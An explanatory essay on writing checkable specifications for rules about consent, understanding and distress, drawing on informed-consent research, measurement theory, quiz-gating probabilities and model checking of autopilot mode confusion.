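# Writing Checkable Specifications About Consent, Understanding and Distress

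## What it means to check a rule about a state of mind

Many rules that people want AI systems to follow refer to a state of mind. For example, "do not proceed unless the user has understood and agreed" could govern a hospital's enrolment software, a home robot or a program that spends money on someone's behalf. Other rules require a system to stop when a person is distressed. People apply such rules to one another by asking, listening and watching faces, but a program can apply them only after someone has replaced the words for mental states with values it can read.

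For the rule about understanding and agreement, a developer might write "proceed only if the user's quiz score is at least 8 out of 10 and the user has clicked 'I agree'." A program can evaluate that condition at any moment and always get a definite answer. But users can meet the condition without understanding or agreeing, since people guess at quizzes and click buttons to make them go away. The written rule that the program evaluates is therefore different from the real rule that people had in mind.

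### The vocabulary of checking

A *latent state*, such as understanding or a passenger's fear of flying, is a condition of a person that others can only infer from the person's words, actions or bodily signals. A *proxy* is an observable quantity that people use in place of a latent state, as the developer uses the quiz score. A *predicate* is a term in a rule that is true or false at a given moment, such as "the score is at least 8". A *specification* is a statement of what a system must or must not do, precise enough that someone can decide whether the system complied. The developer's condition is a specification, but the English sentence behind it is not yet precise enough to be one.

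Social scientists have long used proxies for things they cannot observe directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give the simple example of socioeconomic status. Researchers often measure it by income, which ranks an artist with great wealth and a small income too low. In a more troubling example, several software programs used in American healthcare chose patients for extra care by predicting their costs, on the assumption that costs reflect needs. Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different past costs because their access to care differed. Black patients made up only 18% of those one such program selected, and this could happen without any malfunction in the software.

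*Verification* means showing that a system meets its specification, for instance by proving that the program never proceeds on a score of 7. *Validation* means showing that the specification matches what people wanted, for instance by interviewing users who scored 8 to find out whether they had understood. NASA makes much the same distinction for spacecraft. Verification shows that a product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation shows that it serves its purpose in the environment where people will use it.

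A program can satisfy its specification without doing what was requested, even when no state of mind is involved. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list. The specification requires the output to be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. A verifier (software that checks proofs about programs) will accept it because the verifier has access only to the specification, not to the request behind it. The paper's test set includes 182 specifications that do not match the English requirement but, by design, pass verification.

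Their remedy is to have one AI model translate the specification back into English without seeing the original request, and a second model compare that translation with the request. This can catch a missing clause, but it would not help much with the quiz. "The score is at least 8" correctly translates back to "the user scored at least 8", and someone would have to study people with that score to find out whether they understand, because comparing texts cannot show this.

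Two further terms describe how good a proxy is. *Reliability* is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different judges, give the same answer. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next, which is a clear failure of reliability. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure tracks the state it is named after. A quiz has little construct validity as a measure of understanding if a patient can copy the answers from the leaflet.

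A proxy can be reliable and still invalid. If someone measures a person's height many times with an unbiased ruler, the errors average out. Averaging the heights people report on dating websites does not remove the error, because both men and women tend to overstate them. Similarly, if a patient answers "I'm fine" whatever the circumstances, asking ten times will not improve the measurement.

### Consent

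Philosophers disagree about what consent is. *The Ontology of Consent* (Alexander, 2014) defends the mental account, which holds that consenting means waiving one's objection in one's own mind, and that words or signatures are only evidence of this. On the behavioural account, consent is the outward act itself. A third account requires both, and *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy* (Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2025) adopts it in a formal model of consent for software agents. Writers use these labels differently. *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo, 2022) uses "behavioural view" for an account that requires both the mental state and its communication. Few philosophers hold the purely behavioural version.

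Suppose a phone assistant asks a man whether it may send his medical history to his sister, who is sitting beside him. He does not want it sent. Nobody is pressing him, but he taps "yes" to avoid an awkward moment. He has consented on the behavioural account but not on the mental account. He has not consented on the combined account either, because it requires the mental state as well as the behaviour.

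Renzo describes a case that runs the other way. A parent watches through a security camera as an estranged son is about to take money from the parent's car. The parent cannot reach him, does not want him to become a thief, and so silently waives any objection. Here the mental account finds consent, while the other two accounts find none. (Renzo concedes that intuitions about the case will differ.)

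Keiser (2022), in *The Case for Consent Pluralism*, argues that it is a mistake to look for a single right account of consent, because inner and outward consent protect against different wrongs. Acting against a person's will wrongs them. Acting without adequate evidence of their will also wrongs them, even if they turn out to have been willing, because it exposes them to an unjustified risk. Defenders of the mental account reply that someone who takes such a risk and gets lucky is culpable but has wronged nobody. Keiser answers that imposing the risk is itself a wrong, just as it is wrong to fire a partly loaded gun at someone even if the chamber turns out to be empty.

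Keiser also thinks the combined account is too strict. A woman who wakes her long-term partner with a welcome kiss does nothing wrong, even though her partner has given no outward sign of consent that morning.

The dispute matters to anyone writing a rule. A program can check for an outward act with near certainty, and so avoid acting without any evidence. But it avoids acting against people's will only to the extent that the act reflects what they want. The man with the phone still has his medical history sent against his wishes, even though the assistant's log shows no error.

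The behavioural account, which treats the click as the consent, reduces the problem but does not remove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* says that in medicine, consent is valid only if the person is sufficiently capacitated, informed and voluntary. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) lists nine criteria, including free will, true beliefs, attention and the absence of subjugation. A system could record perhaps two of the nine directly: that a communication took place, and that the person meets statutory conditions such as age. The useful word for the outward sign alone is *assent*, which may or may not come with informed consent.

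### Understanding and distress

How much a person must understand in order to consent is debatable. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (Millum and Bromwich, 2018) sets a low standard. A person must understand that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are being asked to consent to. The last condition is the hardest to apply. In one of the paper's cases, Vincent agrees to have a needle put into his arm for a muscle biopsy. He imagines the kind nurses use to draw blood, but the biopsy needle is far larger, and he would have refused had he known. He understood what would happen in one sense but not in another. Whoever writes a comprehension quiz has to decide whether to ask about the size of the needle, and can't use the scores to settle that question.

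Understanding also differs from feeling that one understands. Millum and Bromwich describe Miguel, a man with advanced lung cancer who joins an early trial of an experimental vaccine. His doctor gives him a full consent form, talks him through the main points and leaves time for questions. A week later she asks whether the risks worry him. "Risks?" he replies. He is sure the vaccine is safe because she is a doctor. If the form had included a box marked "I understand the risks", Miguel would presumably have ticked it in good faith, which would have shown only that he felt confident. The fact that someone presented the information is an even weaker proxy for understanding. Bair, in *Grammar of 'understanding' in informed consent*, holds that institutions now rely on roughly this, presuming that understanding follows from adequate disclosure.

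Distress also differs from its expression. Some people describe severe pain in a flat voice, and others cry at weddings. A camera or a text classifier detects tears, tone and wording, which depend on distress but also on habit, culture and who else is in the room. A system that relies on these signs may therefore miss a person who is suffering quietly or interrupt one who is only complaining.

### A bound with two terms

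It is possible to say exactly how far a check on the written rule supports a claim about the real one. Assume that the written rule has the same form as the real rule, with recorded values in the places where the states stood. If every recorded value matches the person's real state at the moment of decision, the two rules forbid exactly the same actions. So whenever a system breaks the real rule, at least one of two things has happened: it has broken the written rule too, or it has relied on a recorded value that differed from the person's state. The chance that at least one of two events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, which gives

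$$\Pr(\text{system breaks real rule}) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{system breaks written rule}) + \text{measurement gap}.$$

The *measurement gap* is the chance that a predicate's recorded value differs from the person's real state when a rule depends on that predicate. The two kinds of failure need not be independent for the argument to hold, but the assumption about form must be true. If the developer forgot to say that agreement must come before the action, the written rule is wrong in the same way as the sorting specification, and the bound does not cover that mistake.

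Suppose that 1,000 people take the quiz. Of the 900 who understand, 855 pass, and of the 100 who do not, 20 pass by luck. Everyone who passes then agrees and means it, and the program never proceeds without a pass and a click. The program therefore never breaks the written rule, but it breaks the real rule in 20 cases, or 2%. The measurement gap is larger, at 6.5%, because it also counts the 45 people who understood and failed. Their failures deny them a service but do not break the rule, so the bound holds but is well above the actual rate of violations. For a rule such as "stop if the user is distressed", the error that breaks the rule is reading a suffering person as calm.

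The gap depends on the population as well as the quiz. If only 500 of the 1,000 understood and the pass rates within each group stayed the same, 100 people would pass without understanding, and the program would break the real rule in 10% of cases. For the same reason, testing for a rare state produces many false alarms. Gaps also add up across decisions. With a 1% gap at each decision, the bound for fifty decisions is 50%, which is too weak to be a useful guarantee.

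Engineers have good tools for the first term. According to *Intent Formalization* (2026), tests check a specification on finitely many inputs, runtime checks apply it to every execution as it happens, and proofs cover all possible inputs. A proof can bring the first term to zero, but only for a model of the system. The glossary in *Software is infrastructure* (2025) defines formal verification as proving or disproving properties "of a computer system or its formal model". If the model leaves out a network delay, a click can reach the real program after the user has withdrawn it, and the program can break the written rule despite the proof.

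The second term depends on how people's states of mind relate to what they click, score and say, so no proof about the code applies to it. A better quiz or a well-timed second question might lower it, but only a study of people can show that it did.

The usual way to estimate the gap is to compare the proxy with a more trustworthy measure on a sample of people. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, explain the method for economists who use AI to label large collections of text. The researcher writes down an explicit criterion, has experts apply it carefully to a random sample, and uses the disagreements to estimate the AI's errors. This works even when the AI is badly biased. Checking one AI model against another is a poor substitute because models with similar designs and training data tend to make the same mistakes, so two classifiers that both rate a user as calm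 may have missed the same signs of distress.

The experts' judgments are still measurements. Dell and Rambachan separate whether a procedure implements a criterion from whether the criterion captures the concept, and they say that validation cannot show that a measure perfectly captures a latent concept. The measurement gap splits in the same way. The chance that a quiz score misstates a patient's understanding is at most the chance that it disagrees with an expert interviewer plus the chance that the interviewer is wrong. A validation study estimates the first chance, but assessing the second requires indirect evidence of construct validity, such as whether the interviewer's ratings predict what patients later do and whether the ratings reflect understanding rather than fluency or education.

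It makes sense to ask of any attempt to check a rule of this kind which state the actual rule mentions, and on which account of that state. The next questions are what proxy the designers chose and how they validated it, including on which people and against what criterion. It also matters what happens when the proxy is wrong, because a needless pause does little harm, while a medical history sent against someone's will cannot be taken back.

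## Testing whether patients understood what they agreed to

Medicine has had a rule about a state of mind for decades. Outside emergencies, doctors need a patient's informed consent before they treat, and researchers need it before they enrol someone in a trial. Hospitals, courts and ethics committees have to decide whether staff followed the rule, sometimes years later and with little more than a file as evidence. Over time, they turned informed consent into something people can check from the file.

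### Two senses of informed consent

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, argue that "informed consent" has come to mean two different things. One is *autonomous authorisation*, in which a patient who substantially understands a proposal, and whom nobody else substantially controls, intentionally gives a professional permission to go ahead. This requires more than assent. In their example, a patient named John goes along with a treatment plan because his doctor told him to, much as a child submits to a school principal's punishment. John agrees to the treatment but does not use his own authority to permit it.

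The other sense is *effective consent*, meaning consent that satisfies the institution's rules. The rules may call for a signature, the disclosure of certain risks, a witness, a minimum age or a day's wait between the request and the procedure. They mostly regulate the person who asks for consent, and institutions can monitor and enforce them more easily than rules about what goes on in the patient's head.

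A patient can give either kind of consent without the other. In another of their examples, Carol and Martie are nineteen-year-old twins, and Martie has only one kidney. A car accident leaves Martie in urgent need of a transplant. Carol, who has expected something like this for years, talks it over with the surgeons and her friends and agrees to donate. Their parents sue the hospital. Carol authorised the operation as autonomously as anyone could, but her consent was not effective because the legal age for consenting to surgery in their state is twenty-one. If John signs a valid form, his consent is effective, but he has not autonomously authorised the operation.

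Courts did much to establish the institutional sense of informed consent. They have to assign responsibility for injuries in a way that works for every patient, and it is far easier to prove what a doctor disclosed than what a patient understood. The US Supreme Court once defined informed consent simply as giving the patient information about what would be done and its consequences. Faden and Beauchamp object that autonomous authorisation does not even require disclosure. A surgeon about to have an operation she performs every week may understand it well without being told anything.

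Suppose an auditor opens a patient's file and finds the right version of the form, a signature, a witness and the correct dates. All of this bears on effective consent. If the hospital also required patients to pass a comprehension test, the auditor would find a test score in the file as well. Faden and Beauchamp class rules that demand evidence of comprehension with the other institutional rules. Such a rule may well raise the share of effective consents that are also autonomous authorisations, but an auditor who only reads files cannot tell by how much, because that depends on the patients.

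In a newer type of clinical trial, patients can consent in one of the two senses but not the other, even when everybody acts openly. Patients join a large group whose health records researchers follow. Later the researchers pick some of them at random, offer those patients a new treatment, and use the rest as a comparison group. In one version, everyone agrees at the start to random selection and to the use of their data in future trials. Its defenders say that the comparison patients have therefore consented to every part of their participation. Weijer, Goldstein and Taljaard (2017), in *TwiC or treat?*, disagree. They think authorisation requires patients to adopt a trial's purpose as their own, and the comparison patients cannot have done so because nobody has told them what the particular trial is for. An ethics committee can make the arrangement effective by approving a modified consent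 procedure, but the patients will know no more about the trial than before.

### Questionnaires, interviews and teach-back

The Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire, or QuIC, is a widely used test of what trial participants understand. Its designers wrote it for cancer trials and based it largely on the elements of consent that US regulations require. Part A measures objective understanding by asking participants to answer "agree", "disagree" or "unsure" to statements about the trial. One statement is that the treatment under study has been proven to be the best for the patient's type of cancer. The right answer is "disagree", because the purpose of the trial is to find that out. Part B measures subjective understanding by asking participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how well they understood fourteen aspects of the study.

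Atal, Dunne and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants' experiences*, adapted the QuIC for a trial of the drug metformin in pregnant women with gestational diabetes. In part A a correct answer earns 100 points, a wrong one 0 and "unsure" 50. The scores are averaged within thirteen topics and then overall. Part B converts the average rating to a scale from 0 to 100:

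$$\text{subjective score} = 25 \times (\text{average rating} - 1).$$

The fifteen women who completed it averaged 72.4 for objective understanding and 91.7 for subjective understanding. The second figure corresponds to an average rating of about 4.7 out of 5.

The 19-point difference can't be read as the size of patients' overconfidence, because the two scales have different units. A person who answers "unsure" to everything in part A scores 50, and a person who picks among the three answers at random also scores 50 on average. A score of 72 could come from someone who is right about 72% of the topics and wrong about the rest, or from someone who is right about 45% and "unsure" about the others. Both get the same score, but I would worry much more about the first person, who holds false beliefs about the trial.

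The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool has a different purpose. It is an interview that helps a clinician to judge whether a patient is able to make a decision at all, and it comes in one version for treatment and another for research. Moye and Marson (2007), in *Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity in Older Adults*, list the four abilities that American case law looks for:

- *expressing a choice*, which means conveying a reasonably consistent decision;
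- *understanding* the diagnosis, the treatment and its risks and benefits;
- *appreciation*, which means relating those facts to one's own situation;
- *reasoning*, which means comparing the alternatives rationally.

The interviewer explains the patient's condition and the proposed treatment, asks the patient to describe them, and scores each answer 0, 1 or 2. In the research version, the maximum scores are 26 for understanding, 6 for appreciation, 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice. The interviewer keeps the four scores separate, and no total determines whether the patient is competent. Paul Appelbaum, who helped develop the tool, says that evaluators must combine the results with other data before they reach a judgment. Epstein (2008), in *How Reliable is the Competency Assessment Process?*, complains that Appelbaum never specifies which data.

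The tool seems to be rarely used. Karneboge, von Boehn and Haberstroh (2025) report in *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR* that only 4% of psychiatrists use instruments of this kind. They asked 21 international experts what a patient should understand before taking a new class of Alzheimer's drug. The experts reached consensus on 88% of the risks but could not agree on whether the rest belonged in the standard. Someone has to decide which risks a patient must understand before an interviewer can score that understanding.

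*Teach-back* is the simplest method. A clinician explains the procedure and then asks the patient to explain it in return, perhaps with "How would you describe this operation to your brother?" If the patient leaves something out or gets it wrong, the clinician explains that part again and asks again. There is no standard score, but a clinic can record which points the patient explained correctly and how many rounds it took. Because teach-back teaches as well as tests, a clinician who keeps going until the explanation is right will record a success for every patient. These records are of little use unless they also show how the conversations went. Epstein wants doctors to ask questions that patients cannot answer by parroting what they have just heard, but patients can pass teach-back that way if the clinician lets them.

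### What participants turned out to understand

Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, combined 103 studies of 135 groups of trial participants or their parents and guardians. They left out studies of patients with cognitive deficits and studies that tested ways to improve consent. These are the pooled shares of people who understood each item:

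| Item | Understood | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3 |
| Nature of the study (that it is research) | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8 |
| Participation is voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5 |
| Potential benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3 |
| Purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1 |
| Risks and side-effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4 |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% | 55.3–75.7 |
| Alternative treatment after withdrawal | 64.1% | 53.7–73.4 |
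| That the trial compares treatments | 62.9% | 45.5–77.5 |
| That success is uncertain | 62.4% | 50.1–73.2 |
| Able to name at least one risk | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0 |
| Placebo | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6 |
| Randomisation | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7 |

All of these people, or someone acting for them, had been asked to consent to a trial. About a quarter did not understand that they were free to leave it, and nearly half could not name a single risk. Like Miguel, the cancer patient who was surprised to hear that his vaccine trial had risks, many would presumably have said they were well informed.

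The table lists each item separately, but patients need to understand several at once to make an informed decision. If a single group of patients matched the pooled figures exactly, at most 52.1% could have understood everything, because only 52.1% understood randomisation. As few as 27.9% might have understood both randomisation and the freedom to withdraw, if the people who understood one overlapped as little as possible with those who understood the other.

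Participants did worse when they had to answer open-ended questions about the study's purpose, its voluntary nature and their freedom to withdraw, or had to name a risk. Tam and colleagues suggest that closed questions may overestimate understanding, since people can choose from a short list without thinking clearly about the issue. Some researchers questioned participants immediately after the consent discussion and others years later, and those who asked later found fewer people who could name a risk. Some of the people who failed had probably forgotten what they understood when they agreed, which is the understanding that matters for a rule about consent.

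Participants' understanding of these items did not measurably improve over thirty years, even though institutions had that time to refine their forms and procedures. But trials also became more complicated over that period, and Tam and colleagues concede that their analysis may have lacked the statistical power to detect a gain, so the result doesn't show that every effort to improve consent failed.

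Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, included only studies that tested knowledge by questionnaire and made the questionnaire available. They excluded studies that only asked people whether they felt informed. Fourteen studies qualified. The share of participants who understood randomisation ranged from 10% in an Argentine study to 96% in one group of an American study. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, 85% of urban participants but only 21% of rural ones understood that taking part was voluntary.

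Differences between patients can explain some of this spread, but the tests also differed. In an Italian study, participants could look up the answers in the consent form. The share who answered correctly about the benefits ranged from about a third to 97%, depending on whether they found the relevant passage. This tests whether people can use the document, which may be reasonable to expect of someone who will keep the form at home and consult it later. Using the form differs from remembering the benefits, but both are called "comprehension" in the literature.

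The Argentine study also found that 51.4% of participants rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% demonstrated a high level when tested. A rule that relies on patients' own statements of understanding would have accepted many participants who lacked it. People who try to understand AI systems show a similar gap between what they think they understand and what they can demonstrate.

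### When a language model explains the form

Consent forms are part of the problem. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) describes them as long, legalistic and written at an American 11th-grade reading level. Language models are good at simplifying such text. In one study covered by the review *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, GPT-4 lowered the median reading level of 15 medical centres' forms from grade 13.9 to grade 8.9. In a Korean study of liver surgery, however, reviewers rated the model's shorter, more readable versions lower on how they described the risks. None of the document-editing studies in that review showed that patients understood more.

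The most relevant experiment is a randomised trial by Aydin and colleagues on coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* reports that one group of patients went through the usual consent process with a physician, and the other could ask GPT-3 about the procedure. The two groups were about equally satisfied, but the patients with GPT-3 understood the risks significantly better (P < .001). This is encouraging, and the models available at the end of 2026 are far more capable. The trial also illustrates why researchers have to measure comprehension directly, since satisfaction scores alone would not have shown the difference in understanding.

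Many other studies measure only what people report about themselves. After a simulated consultation with GPT-4, 71% of participants felt informed enough to decide. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a study of cancer trials in which over 80% of people reported understanding more after reading GPT-4's summaries. These scores are subjective, like part B of the QuIC, and the Argentine result is a reason not to give them much weight.

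The cancer study also had GPT-4 write multiple-choice questions about the forms, and these agreed with human annotations more than 85% of the time. That would make it easy to attach a quiz to every consent form. But if the same model writes the quiz and explains the form, it may explain the facts the quiz covers and neglect the rest, and scores will then rise more than understanding does. A second test written by people who never saw the explanation would expose this.

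Chatbots have seldom tested users' understanding without being instructed to. *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information* examined what several chatbots said about common cancer operations. Only one answer, from ChatGPT, included any attempt to check whether the user had understood. A developer can easily instruct a model to use teach-back, but would then have to find out how well the model judges users' explanations.

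### Doctors judging the same patients

The judgment of an experienced doctor who has watched a patient discuss the decision seems an obvious standard for checking a comprehension test. Two studies by Daniel Marson and colleagues tested how far such doctors agree with one another.

*Consistency of physician judgments of capacity to consent in mild Alzheimer's disease* (1997) compared five physicians' judgments of whether 29 patients with mild Alzheimer's disease and 16 healthy older people were competent to consent to treatment. The physicians, who had experience with such assessments, separately watched videotapes of each person in a standard consent interview, without knowing who had a diagnosis. They agreed 98% of the time about the healthy people and 56% about the patients.

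For a yes-or-no judgment, 56% is very low. The usual correction for chance is a statistic called kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate to expect if the judges decided independently of one another. Two doctors who tossed coins would agree half the time and have a kappa of about 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. The physicians' kappa for the Alzheimer's patients was 0.14, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance. The outcome for many of these patients would have depended on which doctor they happened to see.

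In the later study, *Consistency of physicians' legal standard and personal judgments of competency* (Marson and colleagues, 2000), five physicians watched videotapes of 21 Alzheimer's patients and 10 healthy people. For each tape, they decided whether the person was competent under each of five specific legal standards, and only then gave their personal judgment. Agreement on the personal judgments about the patients was 76% (kappa 0.48).

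That is a large improvement on 56% and 0.14, and Marson and colleagues conclude that knowing the standards can make judgments more consistent. But the comparison is weaker than a before-and-after test because the patients and the interview were different. About half of the later patients had moderate rather than mild dementia, which may have made some of them easier to judge. No group of doctors judged the later tapes without the standards. I think the standards plausibly helped, since they defined the question the doctors were answering, but we can't tell from these two studies how much of the gain was due to them.

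The physicians agreed most often (84%) about whether a patient had expressed a choice, and least often (67%) about whether the patient appreciated its consequences. As one would expect, they agreed more about the outward act than about the mental state. This pattern is less clear when different tests of capacity are compared. Moye and Marson report that the tests agree well on understanding, only fairly on reasoning and on expressing a choice, and poorly on appreciation.

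Even perfect agreement would show only that the judgments were reliable. Moye and Marson say there is no generally accepted criterion for capacity against which to validate an instrument, so researchers look for indirect signs, such as whether people with dementia score lower and whether two instruments give similar results. They also question whether the tests measure understanding, because scores for it often correlate with the ability to retrieve words from memory. A patient who follows the explanation but can't repeat it may therefore fail. Written cues during the interview might help such a patient, and would make the test a better measure of understanding because scores would depend less on memory.

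### A quiz as a gate

Suppose that a hospital's enrolment software uses a quiz to decide who may proceed to the consent form. The quiz has ten questions with three options each, and the pass mark is eight. One applicant knows six of the answers and guesses the other four. To pass, she needs at least two lucky guesses out of four, each with a chance of one in three. The chance of no lucky guesses is $(2/3)^4 = 16/81$, and the chance of exactly one is $4 \times (1/3) \times (2/3)^3 = 32/81$, so

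$$\Pr(\text{pass}) = 1 - \frac{16}{81} - \frac{32}{81} = \frac{33}{81} \approx 41\%.$$

If the software lets her try again, her chances improve quickly. With three independent attempts she fails only if she fails all three times, so the chance that she gets through is

$$1 - \left(\frac{48}{81}\right)^3 \approx 79\%.$$

She may have learned nothing between attempts. The attempts are independent only if she guesses afresh each time. If the software repeats the same questions and shows her which answers were wrong, she can rule out one option for each missed question per round and be certain to pass by the third attempt.

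Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 700 know all ten answers and 300 know six. With one attempt, about 122 of the 300 pass, making up 15% of everyone who passes. With three attempts, about 238 pass, making up 25%. The software meets its written rule in both cases, since everyone it admits has scored at least eight. If knowing six answers is too little for informed consent, allowing retries, which the rule does not mention, has nearly doubled the measurement gap.

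A designer can make guessing less likely to succeed by adding options or raising the pass mark. With five options per question, the woman's chance of passing on one attempt drops to 18%. With three options and a pass mark of ten, it drops to about 1%, but that mark also fails some people who understand. Someone who knows everything but slips on 5% of questions passes 99% of the time with a pass mark of eight, but only 60% of the time with a pass mark of ten. Adding options does not solve another problem, which Applied Clinical Trials' *informed consent reading and understanding are not same* points out. A multiple-choice question displays the correct answer, so it tests whether people recognise it, but the researcher may want to know whether they can recall it.

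The total score doesn't show which questions a person got wrong. With a pass mark of eight, a patient can be wrong about both the main risk and the right to withdraw and still pass. A better rule would name the questions that everyone must answer correctly and test each of those facts twice, in different words. If guesses are independent, the chance of passing on a fact by guessing would fall from one in three to one in nine. Atal and colleagues' trial suggests that patients should also help choose the questions. In their consent meetings, women most often raised concerns about whether metformin was safe for the baby, which a quiz built only from the general elements of consent could leave out.

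A fixed pass mark also does not account for the seriousness of the decision. Appelbaum recommends a sliding scale, in which doctors require better decision-making from patients when the stakes are higher, and Epstein notes that Appelbaum can cite a presidential ethics commission and the courts in support. On that view, a score of eight might be plenty for a blood test but too low for experimental surgery. The software's rule would then need the seriousness of the decision as a second input, and somebody would have to decide how to grade it.

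### Agreement under pressure

A perfect score doesn't show that the patient agreed freely. A woman whose husband insists that she join a trial can learn every fact about it and answer all ten questions correctly. She would meet Faden and Beauchamp's condition about understanding but not their condition that the decision be free of control by others.

Questionnaires do ask about voluntariness, but they usually ask whether participants *know* that they may refuse. The studies that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska collected contain a few hints about whether participants felt able to refuse. In one, 10% of participants said their own doctor would mind if they dropped out. In another, 10% admitted they had been afraid to ask questions.

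Tam and colleagues found that participants in low-income countries were less likely to understand that taking part was voluntary and that they could withdraw. They suggest that some patients may not dare to refuse because they fear their doctor's disapproval. If so, a patient who answers "no" when asked whether she is free to leave may have understood the form and be describing her situation accurately. Her answer still counts as a failure to understand, and the natural response, explaining the form again, would not help her.

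Hospitals can make pressure less likely by having someone other than the treating doctor ask for consent, seeing the patient without relatives in the room, or imposing a waiting period. An auditor can check that staff took these steps, but the steps don't measure whether the patient was under pressure, and even a frank conversation may not reveal it. One woman in the consent meetings that Atal and colleagues observed said that she had faith in her consultant, and that if he was happy for her to be in the study then she was confident. Faden and Beauchamp allow that a patient can autonomously hand medical decisions over to a doctor, so she may have been doing that, or she may have been deferring to him as John did. She could give the same answers on the QuIC in either case.

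## Modelling what a pilot believes about the autopilot

A hospital can quiz a patient before an operation, but nobody can ask a pilot every few seconds during a climb what the autopilot is doing. Aviation researchers instead wrote down what a pilot would plausibly believe about the autopilot at each moment, in a form a computer can process, and searched for situations in which that belief would be false.

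The false belief that concerned them most is *mode confusion*, in which the operator of an automated system believes it is in one mode when it is in another. A mode is a setting that determines how the system behaves. For example, an airliner's autopilot has one mode for climbing at a fixed rate and another for holding an altitude, and turning the same dial can have different effects in different modes.

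### The climb that did not stop

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) analyses an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet and was cleared to climb to 5,000. The captain entered the new altitude, which armed altitude capture, the function that stops the climb at the chosen altitude. Without it, an aircraft in a climbing mode keeps climbing indefinitely.

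Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot automatically switched into a mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly, which disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain increased the vertical speed to about 4,000 feet a minute. Earlier in the climb, this would only have brought the aircraft to 5,000 feet sooner. Now it cancelled the levelling-off mode, and with capture disarmed, the autopilot would no longer stop the climb at 5,000 feet. The only warning was that a small window on the display had changed from "ALT" to blank. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." The captain then intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The captain was still mistaken about what had happened, because capture had armed and then disarmed.

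### Two state machines

Rushby's method begins by describing the autopilot as a *state machine*, which is a list of the states a system can be in and rules for how events move it from one to another. His version has only two variables, the climbing mode (vertical speed, airspeed, levelling off or altitude hold) and whether altitude capture is armed. Six events can change them. Four are pilot actions, which are selecting vertical speed, airspeed or altitude hold and pressing the capture button. The other two are the aircraft coming near the chosen altitude and reaching it. The model leaves out actual speeds and altitudes because they don't affect how the modes change.

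The next step is to write the pilot's mental model as a second, simpler state machine. Its single variable is true when the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the chosen altitude. Pressing the capture button flips the variable, and reaching the altitude makes it false. Coming near the altitude doesn't change it, since a pilot can reasonably regard levelling off as part of capture.

Rushby then states how the two machines should correspond. The pilot should expect a stop exactly when the autopilot is set to make one:

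$$\text{pilot expects a stop} \iff (\text{capture armed} \;\text{ or }\; \text{levelling off}).$$

Finally, he runs both machines on the same events in a *model checker*, a program that tries every possible event in every state the machines can reach. If it finds a state that violates the condition, it prints the events that led there. Rushby's took 0.24 seconds to find this sequence:

| Event | Autopilot mode | Capture armed | Pilot expects a stop |
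|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No |
| Pilot presses capture button | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft comes near the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes |

The third row satisfies the condition because the aircraft is levelling off. The last row, which describes the captain's situation, violates it.

The model also deliberately allows sequences that could not happen in flight, such as reaching an altitude and then coming near it. If a model that allows too many behaviours contains no violation, a more realistic model that allows only some of them won't contain a violation either. The impossible sequences occasionally cause false alarms, which the analyst has to recognise and remove by adding detail to the model.

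### Testing a repair

Leveson and Palmer had already studied the incident by examining a formal description of the autopilot by hand. They proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude. When Rushby added this change to his model, the checker found a new problem. In the repaired design, selecting altitude hold disarmed capture, but the modelled pilot still expected the aircraft to level off. He changed the design so that altitude hold only suspends capture, and the checker found another problem. A pilot who pressed the capture button again while the aircraft was levelling off would believe that capture was cancelled, but the aircraft would level off anyway. Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button in that mode, and the next run found no violations.

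The final model is small enough to check by hand. Four modes, each with capture armed or disarmed, give eight combinations, and the model can reach seven of them. It can't reach levelling off with capture disarmed, the state in which the captain turned up the vertical speed. Six events in each of seven states make 42 cases, and removing the ignored button press leaves the 41 that the checker tried. Test pilots in a simulator could also cover 41 cases, but model checkers routinely examine tens of millions of states. Rushby says he has no idea whether his model matches the real MD-88 autopilot, so the exercise demonstrates a method without certifying anything about the aircraft.

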